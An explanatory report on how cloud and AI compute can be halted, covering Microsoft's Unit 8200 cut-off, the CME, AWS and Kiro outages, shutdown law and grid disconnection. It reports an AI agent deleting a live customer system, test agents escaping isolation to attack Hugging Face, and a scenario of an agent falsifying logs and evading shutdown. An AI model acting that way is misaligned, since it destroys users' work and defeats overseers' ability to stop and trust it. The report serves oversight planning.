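Microsoft's decision began with a report in *The Guardian* on 6 August 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The company's standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

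The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from Microsoft's president (Smith, 2025). They did not read any of the customer's files. In the records they found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

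Any cloud company holds records of this kind because billing requires it to know how much storage a customer used, in which region, and which services the customer ran. Encryption can hide a file's contents but not its size. But such records cannot show whether a large store of audio contains intercepted calls or recorded lectures. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not obtain under its privacy commitments. The Decoder criticises the inquiry because nobody examined the data. Microsoft apparently acted because its records matched what the journalists' sources had described, and it might not have investigated without those sources.

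On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's *subscriptions*, the accounts under which Azure groups and bills a customer's services, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, describes the company continuing to supply the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. Microsoft also continued its work to protect Israel against cyberattacks.

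#### What the unit could take with it

Unit 8200 had 50 days between the *Guardian*'s report and Microsoft's announcement. It seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to *Guardian* reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put them on AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment. Lawfare cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said they had expected the decision, backed up the data and suffered no operational damage. The officials had good reason to play down any harm, but a backup would have been easy to make in 50 days.

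Recordings are ordinary files that a customer can copy to any cloud. The unit could not copy Microsoft's AI services, so it would have had to adapt its software to another company's services. That may have taken weeks, but AWS and Google also sell translation and speech recognition.

An immediate suspension would have left the unit less time to copy its data. It would also have punished a customer based on a newspaper article, before Microsoft had checked anything. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules, and there is no public sign that Microsoft restored any of them.

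Microsoft's later reforms mostly concern its own organisation. It is tightening its checks before signing national-security contracts and has opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages staff with security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may know things about a customer's project that they are not allowed to tell head office, so local staff could understand a surveillance system that headquarters knows about only from its invoices. In May 2026 the company removed the head of its Israeli branch, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army's use of Azure* (2026), which relays a report in the Israeli business newspaper *Globes*. JNS reported that the ministry still expected to renew important Microsoft contracts, but on a smaller scale.

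### Two ways to stop a service

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Department, for foreigners; Anthropic, for everyone else | Microsoft |
| Who carried it out | Anthropic and its resellers | Microsoft |
| Who lost service | All customers worldwide | One ministry, on certain subscriptions |
| What continued | All other Claude models | The ministry's other Microsoft services |
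| Time to act | About four hours from the letter to the AWS notice | 50 days from the first report |
| Who could reverse it | Anthropic and its resellers, once the government agreed | Microsoft |
| What customers could keep | Their own data, but not the model | Their data, which they could load into another cloud |

Microsoft could make a narrow cut-off because it was looking for one customer, whose name was on the contract. Lutnick's order depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic had never recorded. A government that wants a narrow suspension therefore has to define it by something the supplier already records, such as an account, an organisation or a billing address. Lutnick's second letter listed organisations, so Anthropic could begin restoring their access without first establishing users' nationalities.

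The two customers' options also differed. A company that relied on Fable 5 could not have backed up the model, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. A warning of four hours or 50 days would only have given it time to adapt its software to another model. Unit 8200 owned what it most needed, so even a short warning was valuable.

Neither customer could keep the service on by using its own country's laws or hardware. Israel had no authority over a data centre in the Netherlands. If the recordings had been on Microsoft servers in Israel, officials might have been able to seize the machines. But Microsoft could still have disabled the accounts from abroad, much as an American operator could at Stargate UAE.

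Competing suppliers limited the effect of both the suspension and the cut-off. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted to repeat the Amazon researchers' demonstration during those 18 days could have used Kimi K2.7, whose developer is in China and had not received a letter from Lutnick. Microsoft's refusal to store the recordings could not prevent Amazon from accepting them.

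## Three outages: cooling, automation and an AI agent

Microsoft and the US government chose which users to cut off, whereas accidents are less selective and can affect layers that nobody would choose to use in a dispute. In the last three months of 2025, a mistake in a cooling plant halted some of the world's largest markets, a fault in Amazon's network automation disrupted its Virginia region, and an AI agent reportedly deleted a system that Amazon's customers were using.

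### A cooling plant stops CME's markets

CME Group runs one of the largest exchanges for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or government bonds. Its main computers are in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, about 50 miles from Chicago. In 2016, CME sold the building to the data-centre company CyrusOne and leased back space in it for 15 years. CyrusOne then ran the power and cooling, while CME ran the trading system.

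Another company may have operated the valves. Carrier Management (2025) reports that CyrusOne had outsourced facility work at about 50 North American sites to the property-services company JLL. Some potential tenants went elsewhere, partly because they wanted more of CyrusOne's own staff on site in an emergency.

The trouble began on 26 November 2025, the day before Thanksgiving, when workers prepared the cooling towers for freezing weather. According to CyrusOne, quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers, which overloaded the cooling system. CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

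CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 am Chicago time on 27 November, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME told its own clients that trading had halted at 8:41 pm, more than 16 hours later. By then the temperature inside the data centre had passed 38°C despite the frigid weather, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The halt lasted more than ten hours and affected trading from Tokyo to London. Data-centre operators often aim for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so this failure exceeded the allowance for a whole century.

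CyrusOne says the building never lost power, but the machines became too hot to run. That was enough to stop the trading system, whether or not anyone in the building had a password to it or meant to stop it. CME's administrators could not fix the overheating through software.

#### The backup site in New York

CME could have kept its markets open by moving them to a backup site near New York. It decided against this because it expected a short outage, based on information that presumably came from CyrusOne. The move would also have been complicated. Trading firms compete for positions close to the Aurora site to save fractions of a second, and the switch would have left their machines hundreds of miles from the exchange.

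The landlord therefore had an influence that would not appear in any lease or access list. A tenant deciding whether to wait or move needs to know how long the repair will take, and only the people in the plant room can estimate that. If their estimate is too optimistic, the tenant waits too long.

CyrusOne had to restore some cooling before CME could reopen its markets. It restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. After the markets reopened, some trading firms still held back until they were sure the problem was fixed.

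CyrusOne has since revised its cold-weather procedures and put more engineers on site. CME Group (2026) says a disaster-recovery site in Dallas has been open for testing since June 2026. Google is also preparing a cloud region in Aurora for CME's markets, and CME plans to move livestock trading there in late 2027. The Dallas site should make CME less dependent on one building, but the move to Google's cloud will enable another company to halt CME's trading.

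Industry executives told Bloomberg that better automation could have overridden the workers' mistakes at Aurora. It might have, but automation in the plant can also cause an outage. In October 2026 a cable fault cut the main electricity supply to one of Google's London data centres. A misconfigured industrial controller then contributed to a disruption of about six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

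### How quickly AI racks overheat

CME had most of a day between the first warning and the halt, but the operator of a dense AI cluster might have less than a minute after its coolant stopped. Many AI racks use *cold plates*, which are metal plates attached to the chips that have liquid flowing through them. The plates and chips can absorb little heat, so the temperature climbs as soon as the flow stops.

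*Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives the best measured figure for how quickly a cooling failure affects servers. In an earlier study, liquid-cooled servers at full load began to *throttle*, or slow themselves down for protection, about 30 seconds after the liquid stopped. Air-cooled data centres typically allow at least a minute and often several. But the liquid-cooled servers in the study drew no more than 160 watts each. ASHRAE wants new tests on chips that give off up to 1,000 watts each, which could heat up faster.

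A rough calculation gives a similar answer for more powerful equipment. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a computing module that produces 5,000 watts of heat, weighs 25 kg and takes 500 joules per kilogram to warm by 1°C. Without cooling, its temperature initially rises by 5,000 ÷ (25 × 500) = 0.4°C per second. If it can safely warm by 25°C, it reaches its limit in about a minute. The paper is about data centres in space, but the same arithmetic applies on the ground.

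Other estimates are shorter. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) gives most cold-plate systems "seconds" after a pump fails. Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling equipment, puts the time for a single high-power chip at under a second. Vertiv has an interest in alarming its customers, but a single chip also has much less mass to absorb heat than a whole module. A reasonable range for a rack at full load is a few seconds to about a minute.

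That is too fast for a technician to respond, and probably too fast for software to move the work elsewhere. The chips have to slow down or switch off automatically, and a training run would lose any progress since its last saved copy. Stopping the coolant therefore halts an AI cluster almost as quickly as opening the breakers, and is more likely to damage it.

#### Who runs the pumps

Liquid cooling also makes it harder to say who holds this power. With air cooling, the facility operator delivers cold air to the front of the rack, and the servers' own fans draw it through. Davis and Bizo found no agreed division of responsibility for liquid cooling. Manufacturers often ship racks with their own pumping units. The cluster operator's staff may then look after the pumps while the facility operator supplies them with chilled water, so either company could stop the cooling.

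The two also have to plan together for power cuts. In most data centres, batteries back up the servers but not the cooling, so the chips may keep running without coolant until the generators start. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends spare pumps and tanks of stored coolant for this gap.

A cooling failure can shut down servers even when one company runs both the plant and the servers. On 7 May 2026, several cooling units failed at once in one of AWS's own data halls in Virginia, and the affected racks shut down. The failure halted nearly all trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for several hours, according to InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading Outage* (2026). Coinbase's design prolonged the outage because the software that matched buyers with sellers was tied to the affected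 part of AWS's region.

### The fault in Amazon's automation

In October 2025 AWS lost much of its ability to manage its machines in Virginia, although they still had power and cooling. The fault began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS systems depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company kept those addresses up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new list, or plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect, so that the failure of one copy would not matter. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other:

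1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally applied its old plan, overwriting the newer one. It did not repeat its check, which was now out of date.
4. The other Enactor was clearing away old plans. It deleted this one, although it was now in use, and DynamoDB's main address in the region became blank.
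5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state, which prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

Each program worked as designed, but the automation could not undo the result. Engineers identified the source within an hour and restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am.

#### Why recovery took until the afternoon

For more than 11 hours after that, customers still could not start new servers normally. The delay came from the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a *lease* on each server, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the fault, the leases gradually expired. AWS does not place new work on a server without a lease, so requests for new servers failed even though the hardware was working.

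When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Many attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming requests and restarted some of the management machines, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again. But the system that sends network settings to new servers now had its own backlog, so some of those servers started without a working connection.

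Automatic health checks then made the outage worse. They tested servers that had not yet received their network settings, marked them as faulty and took them out of service, then put them back when the next test succeeded. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic response to these checks to return healthy servers to service. AWS removed its last limits on new servers at 1:50 pm, 14 hours after the original fault.

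### Work that continues without a control plane

According to AWS, servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, which is the aim of its static stability principle. However, a program that relied on DynamoDB could still fail.

The same outage made it harder for customers to change what those servers were doing. This table covers the period before AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses. Entries marked "probably" are inferences, because AWS explains how the leases work but does not report whether anyone tried and failed to stop a server.

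| What a customer wanted to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep an existing server running | Worked |
| Start a new server | Often failed |
| Stop or reboot a server through AWS | Probably failed on more servers as leases expired |
| Sign in to AWS's web console | Failed for many customers until 1:25 am |
| Open a support case | Failed until 2:40 am |
| Log in to a running server and stop a program | Probably worked |

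Suppose our model had been running on 1,000 AWS servers in Virginia that night, without using DynamoDB. It would have kept answering questions, while its operator might have been unable to sign in to AWS, switch off the servers or ask for help. The fault had also broken some of the internal tools that AWS's engineers used, and under the Nitro design they could not log in to the customer's machines instead.

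When the control plane fails, work can therefore keep running while operators lose their usual means of stopping it. The model operator would have needed a method that did not depend on AWS's control plane, such as a separate login to each server or a block on users in its own software. AWS could also have sent an electrician to cut the power at the breakers. Somebody who wanted to protect a running model from its administrators might therefore try to disable the control plane, although they would then be unable to replace servers that failed.

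How long work keeps running during an outage depends on how often it needs something renewed. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not keep running as long as an ordinary server. When the credentials on some of its machines expired, its automation tried to replace the machines but could not start new ones, which left customers' systems unavailable. Staff restored the last of these systems at 4:05 am the next day, long after the rest of the region had recovered.

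In response, AWS turned off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until the fault could be fixed. It is also limiting how much capacity a single load balancer (which distributes requests among servers) can remove when health checks fail. That limit resembles the quotas AWS puts on its employees' permissions, and it should help even if the next fault has a different cause.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

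In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS. Kiro can carry out changes as well as suggest them. According to The Decoder's account of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours.

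Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted the company about the event, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second such outage at AWS.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon objected to blaming the AI, but it did not deny that Kiro had made the change. An engineer's role (a set of permissions attached to an account) allowed more than it should have, and Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length.

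A February 2026 failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, supports Amazon's point. An ordinary clean-up program, with no AI agent involved, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of network addresses, causing a six-hour outage, according to Haranas.

But an agent makes excessive permissions more dangerous. A programmer can list the commands in an ordinary program, whereas an agent chooses its commands while it runs. An engineer who asks it to fix a fault may not realise that it could delete something until it has done so. Rebuilding from scratch can be a sensible way to repair a test system, but a terrible way to repair one that customers are using. The misconfigured role allowed the deletion, and Kiro, if the report is right, chose to carry it out.

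#### How an agent gets its user's authority

A coding agent is a program that repeatedly prompts an AI model for the next action and carries it out. If an engineer starts the agent from their own account, it usually sends its commands with that account's credentials. The control plane checks whether the account is allowed to perform an action, but not normally whether the command came from a person or a model. If the account is allowed to delete a live system, the agent can therefore delete it too, even when its task is to change a single setting.

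The December case seems to have worked this way. According to The Decoder's account of the *Financial Times* report, Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as human operators, and no second person checked the changes. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A request for approval also protects a system only if the person answering it understands the proposed command, and the Pentagon's digital escorts often did not.

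An operator can avoid this by giving the agent its own account with fewer permissions. That account might let the agent read a system's records and restart a program, but not delete anything. NVIDIA's rule for cooling is stricter, because it only lets an agent propose a temperature.

These limits would matter more on an AI cluster than on a billing tool. An agent with a cluster administrator's rights could direct the system as well as halt it, by removing a model from the scheduler, starting another or changing who had access. Revoking its credentials would stop further commands but not restore anything it had already deleted.

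#### What Amazon changed

After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to *production*, the systems that customers use. This addresses the weakness as long as the reviewer sees the agent's commands and not just a description of the task.

A related dispute in March concerned Amazon's shopping website. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. In its second public correction in three weeks, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Removing the tool's permissions would not have prevented that mistake, because the engineer carried it out with valid permissions.

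Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. That denial is compatible with the peer review rule it announced in February, if the rule applies to everyone who changes a live system. A general rule is probably better, since Amazon may not always know whether a model suggested an engineer's command.

### From accidents to deliberate shutdowns

Accidents are good evidence of what depends on what. The November 2025 outage proved that CyrusOne could halt CME's markets, which an outsider could only have guessed before. The AWS outage showed that a blank address could stop servers from starting, through a chain of dependencies that few customers could have known about.

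These outages are much weaker evidence about how long a deliberate shutdown would last. CyrusOne brought its chief executive and its best engineers to Aurora to restore the cooling. A landlord that wanted the computers off would leave the chillers off, and the tenant could not control when they restarted. But a planned shutdown with everyone's cooperation should be easier to reverse than an accident, because staff can save their work and stop the machines in order.

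The CME outage also does not show that closing one building would keep a service offline. CME stayed in Aurora because it expected the cooling to return soon. If CyrusOne had announced that the site would be closed for a month, CME would have had a strong reason to move to New York, and trading might have resumed sooner than it did.

The accidents that become public are also a biased sample. When a spare pump starts or a second site takes over, customers may never hear that anything failed, so well-known outages make data centres look easier to halt than they are.

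It is hard to learn from an accident whether anyone could resist a shutdown. At Aurora and in Virginia, everybody was trying to get the systems running again, and nobody was cancelling a colleague's credentials, moving a model to another site or refusing an order. To find out whether it could stop a model despite such resistance, an operator would have to run an exercise in which one team tries to halt a model on a test cluster while another tries to keep it running.

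## Ordering a data centre to stop: US law and the electricity supply

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, but it did not become law. The bill would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" before they started training, which meant being able to stop the training run and every copy of the model they controlled. If a customer rented enough computing power to train one of these models, the company operating the cluster would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

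At a site like Abilene, the first duty would have fallen on OpenAI and the second on Oracle. Oracle probably has this power already, but it could give it up in a contract or fail to maintain it, and the bill would have prevented both. Crusoe would probably have had no duty, because it operates no computers.

The cluster duty applied only to very large clusters, those that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. NVIDIA's highest advertised speed for a GB200 rack is about 1.44 × 10^18, so the 56 racks in our example would reach about 8 × 10^19. That is just under the threshold, so the duty would not cover them unless they belonged to a larger cluster. A model needs far fewer computers to answer questions than it needed for training, so the bill was better suited to stopping a training run than to stopping a finished model.

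The best-known objection concerned models that anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that developers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else could switch off. By then legislators had narrowed the original developer's duty to copies it controlled. This largely answered her objection, but it left the cluster operator as the only company with a duty to stop a downloaded copy, and only if the customer had rented enough computing power.

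Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the shutdown duties, but his argument also applies to the cluster threshold.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, including how they would respond to a serious incident, and to report such incidents to the state. Unlike the earlier bill, it does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and it places no duties on the company that owns the computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that state AI laws across the US likewise require companies to report, assess or disclose things but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

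### Cloud companies as enforcers

SB 1047's cluster duty resembles a broader proposal from the same year. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should regulate advanced AI partly through the companies that supply the computers. Those companies would protect models from theft, record who used how much computing power, verify what customers told them, and in some cases enforce the rules. For example, they could refuse to serve an unlicensed developer or disable a system that was spreading out of control. Governments already use airlines and banks in this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and banks must act against suspicious payments.

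A cloud company could do much of this with information it already has. Billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to tell a training run from a model answering questions, and to estimate how much computing either has used. They don't show what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. The company could therefore enforce an order against a named customer fairly easily, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, but would struggle to enforce a rule about how a model behaves.

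The idea works best when the cloud company and the lab are independent of each other. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover AI companies that use their own computers, but such a company would be enforcing the rules against itself. At Colossus, if the law made SpaceX responsible for disabling dangerous models, it would be judging a competitor whose chips it might want back. A sensible version would have a public body make the decision and the cloud company only carry it out.

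The proposal also needs other countries to adopt similar rules, or customers could move their work abroad. In the United States, it suffered a setback in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order it built on. That order, issued by President Biden, would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs.

### The authority to stop and the means to do it

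*The Law of Stop* separates the question of whether a system can be interrupted from the question of who is allowed to interrupt it, which the phrase "kill switch" conflates. It adds the questions of what evidence should justify a stop and whose knowledge should count in the decision.

A stop button is not enough if nobody presses it in time. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later. The button worked, and everyone there had the right to press it. In a data centre, the person beside the switch may lack that right and may be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

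Perez examined 1,213 incidents involving harmful AI systems and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where somebody could have stopped it, the missing element was usually legal authority if the harm was economic, social or a matter of false information, and technical means if the harm was physical or the system was an agent. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are rough. The distinction is still useful, because a new legal power would do little for an operator who had no technical means of stopping its agents.

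Of forty rules and guidelines from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they should preserve or when they may restart. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but does not specify who may press it. An American executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced AI but does not name anyone who may halt a model.

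An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to find the right system to stop. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents set up their own message board and escaped to the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and until then officials who wanted to cut the agents' power would not have known which data centre to contact.

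#### Checking that an order is real

A legal power to stop data centres would also need a way to authenticate the orders. Suppose a caller tells the night manager at Abilene that the government wants the campus shut down at once. Obeying every such call would let any caller shut down a gigawatt of computing, but waiting to hear from the company's lawyers may delay a genuine shutdown until it is too late.

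Digital signatures could solve part of this. An agency would sign the order, and the site would check the signature on a device not connected to the cluster. The manager could then call the agency back on a number agreed in advance. These precautions should not depend on the operator's ordinary email or login system, because an AI agent that had taken over those systems could forge an order or block a real one. The site should check an order to restart at least as carefully, since a false one could put a dangerous system back online.

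Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it, similar to what SB 1047 would have required for large clusters. The article also calls for emergency authority over infrastructure suppliers, for regulators and independent evaluators to have access to evidence, and for fallback plans in case a stop fails.

### Six steps, ending with the grid

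In October 2026, four political scientists examined whether American officials could stop a runaway AI system by cutting its electricity. Their Brown University report, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". It set out six responses, from the most precise to the bluntest. The Abilene column below is inferred from how work is known to be divided at the site.

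| Step | Who acts | At Abilene | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the business using the model | OpenAI | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud company | OpenAI or Oracle | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | OpenAI | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
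| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | Crusoe | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, landlord | The campus's carriers and Crusoe | One connection is missed, or the legal authority is doubtful |
| 6. Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | The local utility and Texas's grid operator | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

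Officials would reach the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act. The AI system might have taken over the tools for monitoring and stopping it, or people might not agree quickly enough that it was out of control. All four failures would be very unlikely to happen at once by accident. But an AI system trying to avoid a shutdown would have reason to cause them all, for instance by deceiving the people who would otherwise order it.

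#### The colocation scenario

In the report's main scenario, which is far less severe than a global catastrophe, a medium-sized company licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new accounts for itself under the company's verified billing arrangement and starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

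In this scenario the original developer cannot shut the agent down, because the licence covers what the company may build but gives the developer no control over the adapted model or its servers. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials either, because nobody has a complete list of them. The landlord could still stop the agent by opening the breakers to cut the power.

Landlords, however, have little reason to cut off a paying tenant because of a warning they cannot check. If the warning were wrong, the tenant might sue. A court order would protect the landlord, which is why Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic option when companies will not act voluntarily.

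A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side. In this scenario the government would have a plausible case, since breaking into hospitals' computers is a crime. But officials would have difficulty proving that this tenant's servers were responsible, because they would need better evidence than the tenant's falsified logs. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) stresses the resulting delay, which might give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere.

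The report identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup electricity on the site, and uncertainty over which laws and institutions apply. It also acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on new computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

In a catastrophe, officials and companies might ignore the legal obstacles, as the report acknowledges. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving an order with a weak legal basis, but it was easy to find, controlled access to the models and was willing to obey. None of these conditions holds in the colocation scenario. Congress could restore some of the lost time by protecting landlords from lawsuits if they shut down a tenant in good faith at the government's request. This would cost very little, but the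 landlord would still have to be willing to act.

### What happens when the grid supply is cut

Even a utility with a valid order might not stop the computers. In a typical data centre with full backup, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The voltage drops, and within milliseconds a device called an *uninterruptible power supply* starts feeding the servers from batteries. The servers keep working.
2. The building's controls start the diesel generators, which usually take well under a minute to reach full speed.
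3. An automatic switch connects the generators, and the batteries begin to recharge.
4. The generators carry the building until the grid returns or the fuel runs out. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours' fuel on site for its ratings.

Fuel deliveries can extend this indefinitely. The 56 racks in our example draw about 130 kilowatts each, which comes to a little over 7 MW, or perhaps 10 MW with cooling. Large diesel generators burn roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the building would need about 65,000 litres a day, or about two road tankers. Officials who had cut the grid supply could try to stop the tankers, but they would need authority for that too. At a site with its own gas turbines, such as Abilene, they would have to get someone to close a pipeline valve.

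Not every AI site has backup power for its chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid supply at its Fairwater site in Atlanta was reliable enough for it to do without backup generators and batteries for its AI chips. Training can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, so a company that builds mainly for training may save a lot of money by leaving out this equipment. The Atlanta site is one of the five largest in Epoch's directory, and a utility could apparently halt its chips by opening a breaker. Grid disconnection is therefore a better tool against some of the largest sites than the Brown report's general conclusion implies, though officials would still need the legal power to order it.

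#### The morning of 22 July

The best evidence that backup power works on a large scale comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. At about 7:55 am on 22 July 2026, a huge amount of demand dropped off the grid in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest group of data centres. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

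PJM (2026) later explained that nearly 4,000 MW of data centres had disconnected and switched to their own backup supplies. That is more than four times the capacity of the computers at Abilene. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, described it as the largest such event in PJM's history. The data centres' equipment, which is built to protect the servers from a poor supply, made the switch automatically, without anyone ordering it.

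A smaller event in the same area in July 2024 shows how this can happen. According to NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, a faulty power line caused six voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. Some data centres had equipment that counted the dips and switched the site to backup power after the third. Staff had to reconnect those sites by hand, so the facility operator, not the utility, decided when they returned to the grid.

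These events caused far more trouble for the grid than for the computers. When demand suddenly falls by thousands of megawatts, power stations generate too much electricity, and operators must quickly rebalance the system. An official who ordered a utility to disconnect a gigawatt campus without warning would create a smaller version of the same problem. Giving the grid operator a few minutes' notice would help, as long as the warning did not also reach the AI system.

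PJM now wants large data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, a requirement known as *ride-through*. This would make the grid more stable but would not make the computers easier to stop.

#### The emergency power-off switch

An *emergency power-off* switch disconnects equipment from the batteries and generators as well as from the grid, so backup power cannot keep it running. The US electrical code describes this switch for computer rooms, mainly to protect people during a fire. It cuts power to all the computing equipment in the room and to the room's own cooling. Builders can avoid the requirement by using ordinary wiring methods, and many operators prefer not to have the switch because someone might press it by accident.

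An emergency power-off switch, where a data centre has one, is the closest equivalent to the stop button beside an escalator. It is normally wired directly to the breakers, so a program that had taken over the cluster's software could not block it. But each switch covers one room or one electrical system, and a large campus may have dozens. Someone must also be on site to press it, usually an employee of the facility operator. The switch therefore helps a government stop a model only if the government has authority over that person.

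### Powers meant to relieve the grid

Governments have recently gained new ways to take data centres off the grid, because demand for electricity is growing faster than supply. These measures are meant to free electricity for other customers, so a data centre can meet the grid operator's needs and keep running on its own generators.

Texas's SB 6, signed in June 2025, is the clearest example. Utility Dive reports that large users that provide no critical service must also accept cuts during a *firm load shed*, when the grid operator ERCOT has to cut customers off to prevent a wider blackout. The requirement applies to sites connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The requirement may therefore cover only the newer part of the Abilene campus, since Oracle's first racks arrived there earlier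 that year.

Some commentators called this part of the law a kill switch, but Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6* explains that at an earlier stage of an emergency, ERCOT may direct a large customer either to use less power or to run its backup generators. A separate voluntary programme for sites of 75 MW or more offers the same choice. The owner of a profitable AI cluster would presumably choose the generators.

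PJM's powers work in a similar way. During a winter storm in January 2026, it asked the energy secretary for permission to direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort before blackouts. The secretary agreed the same day. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* describes a second order in May. PJM had not needed to use this authority by the time it drew up its August proposal, according to News From The States.

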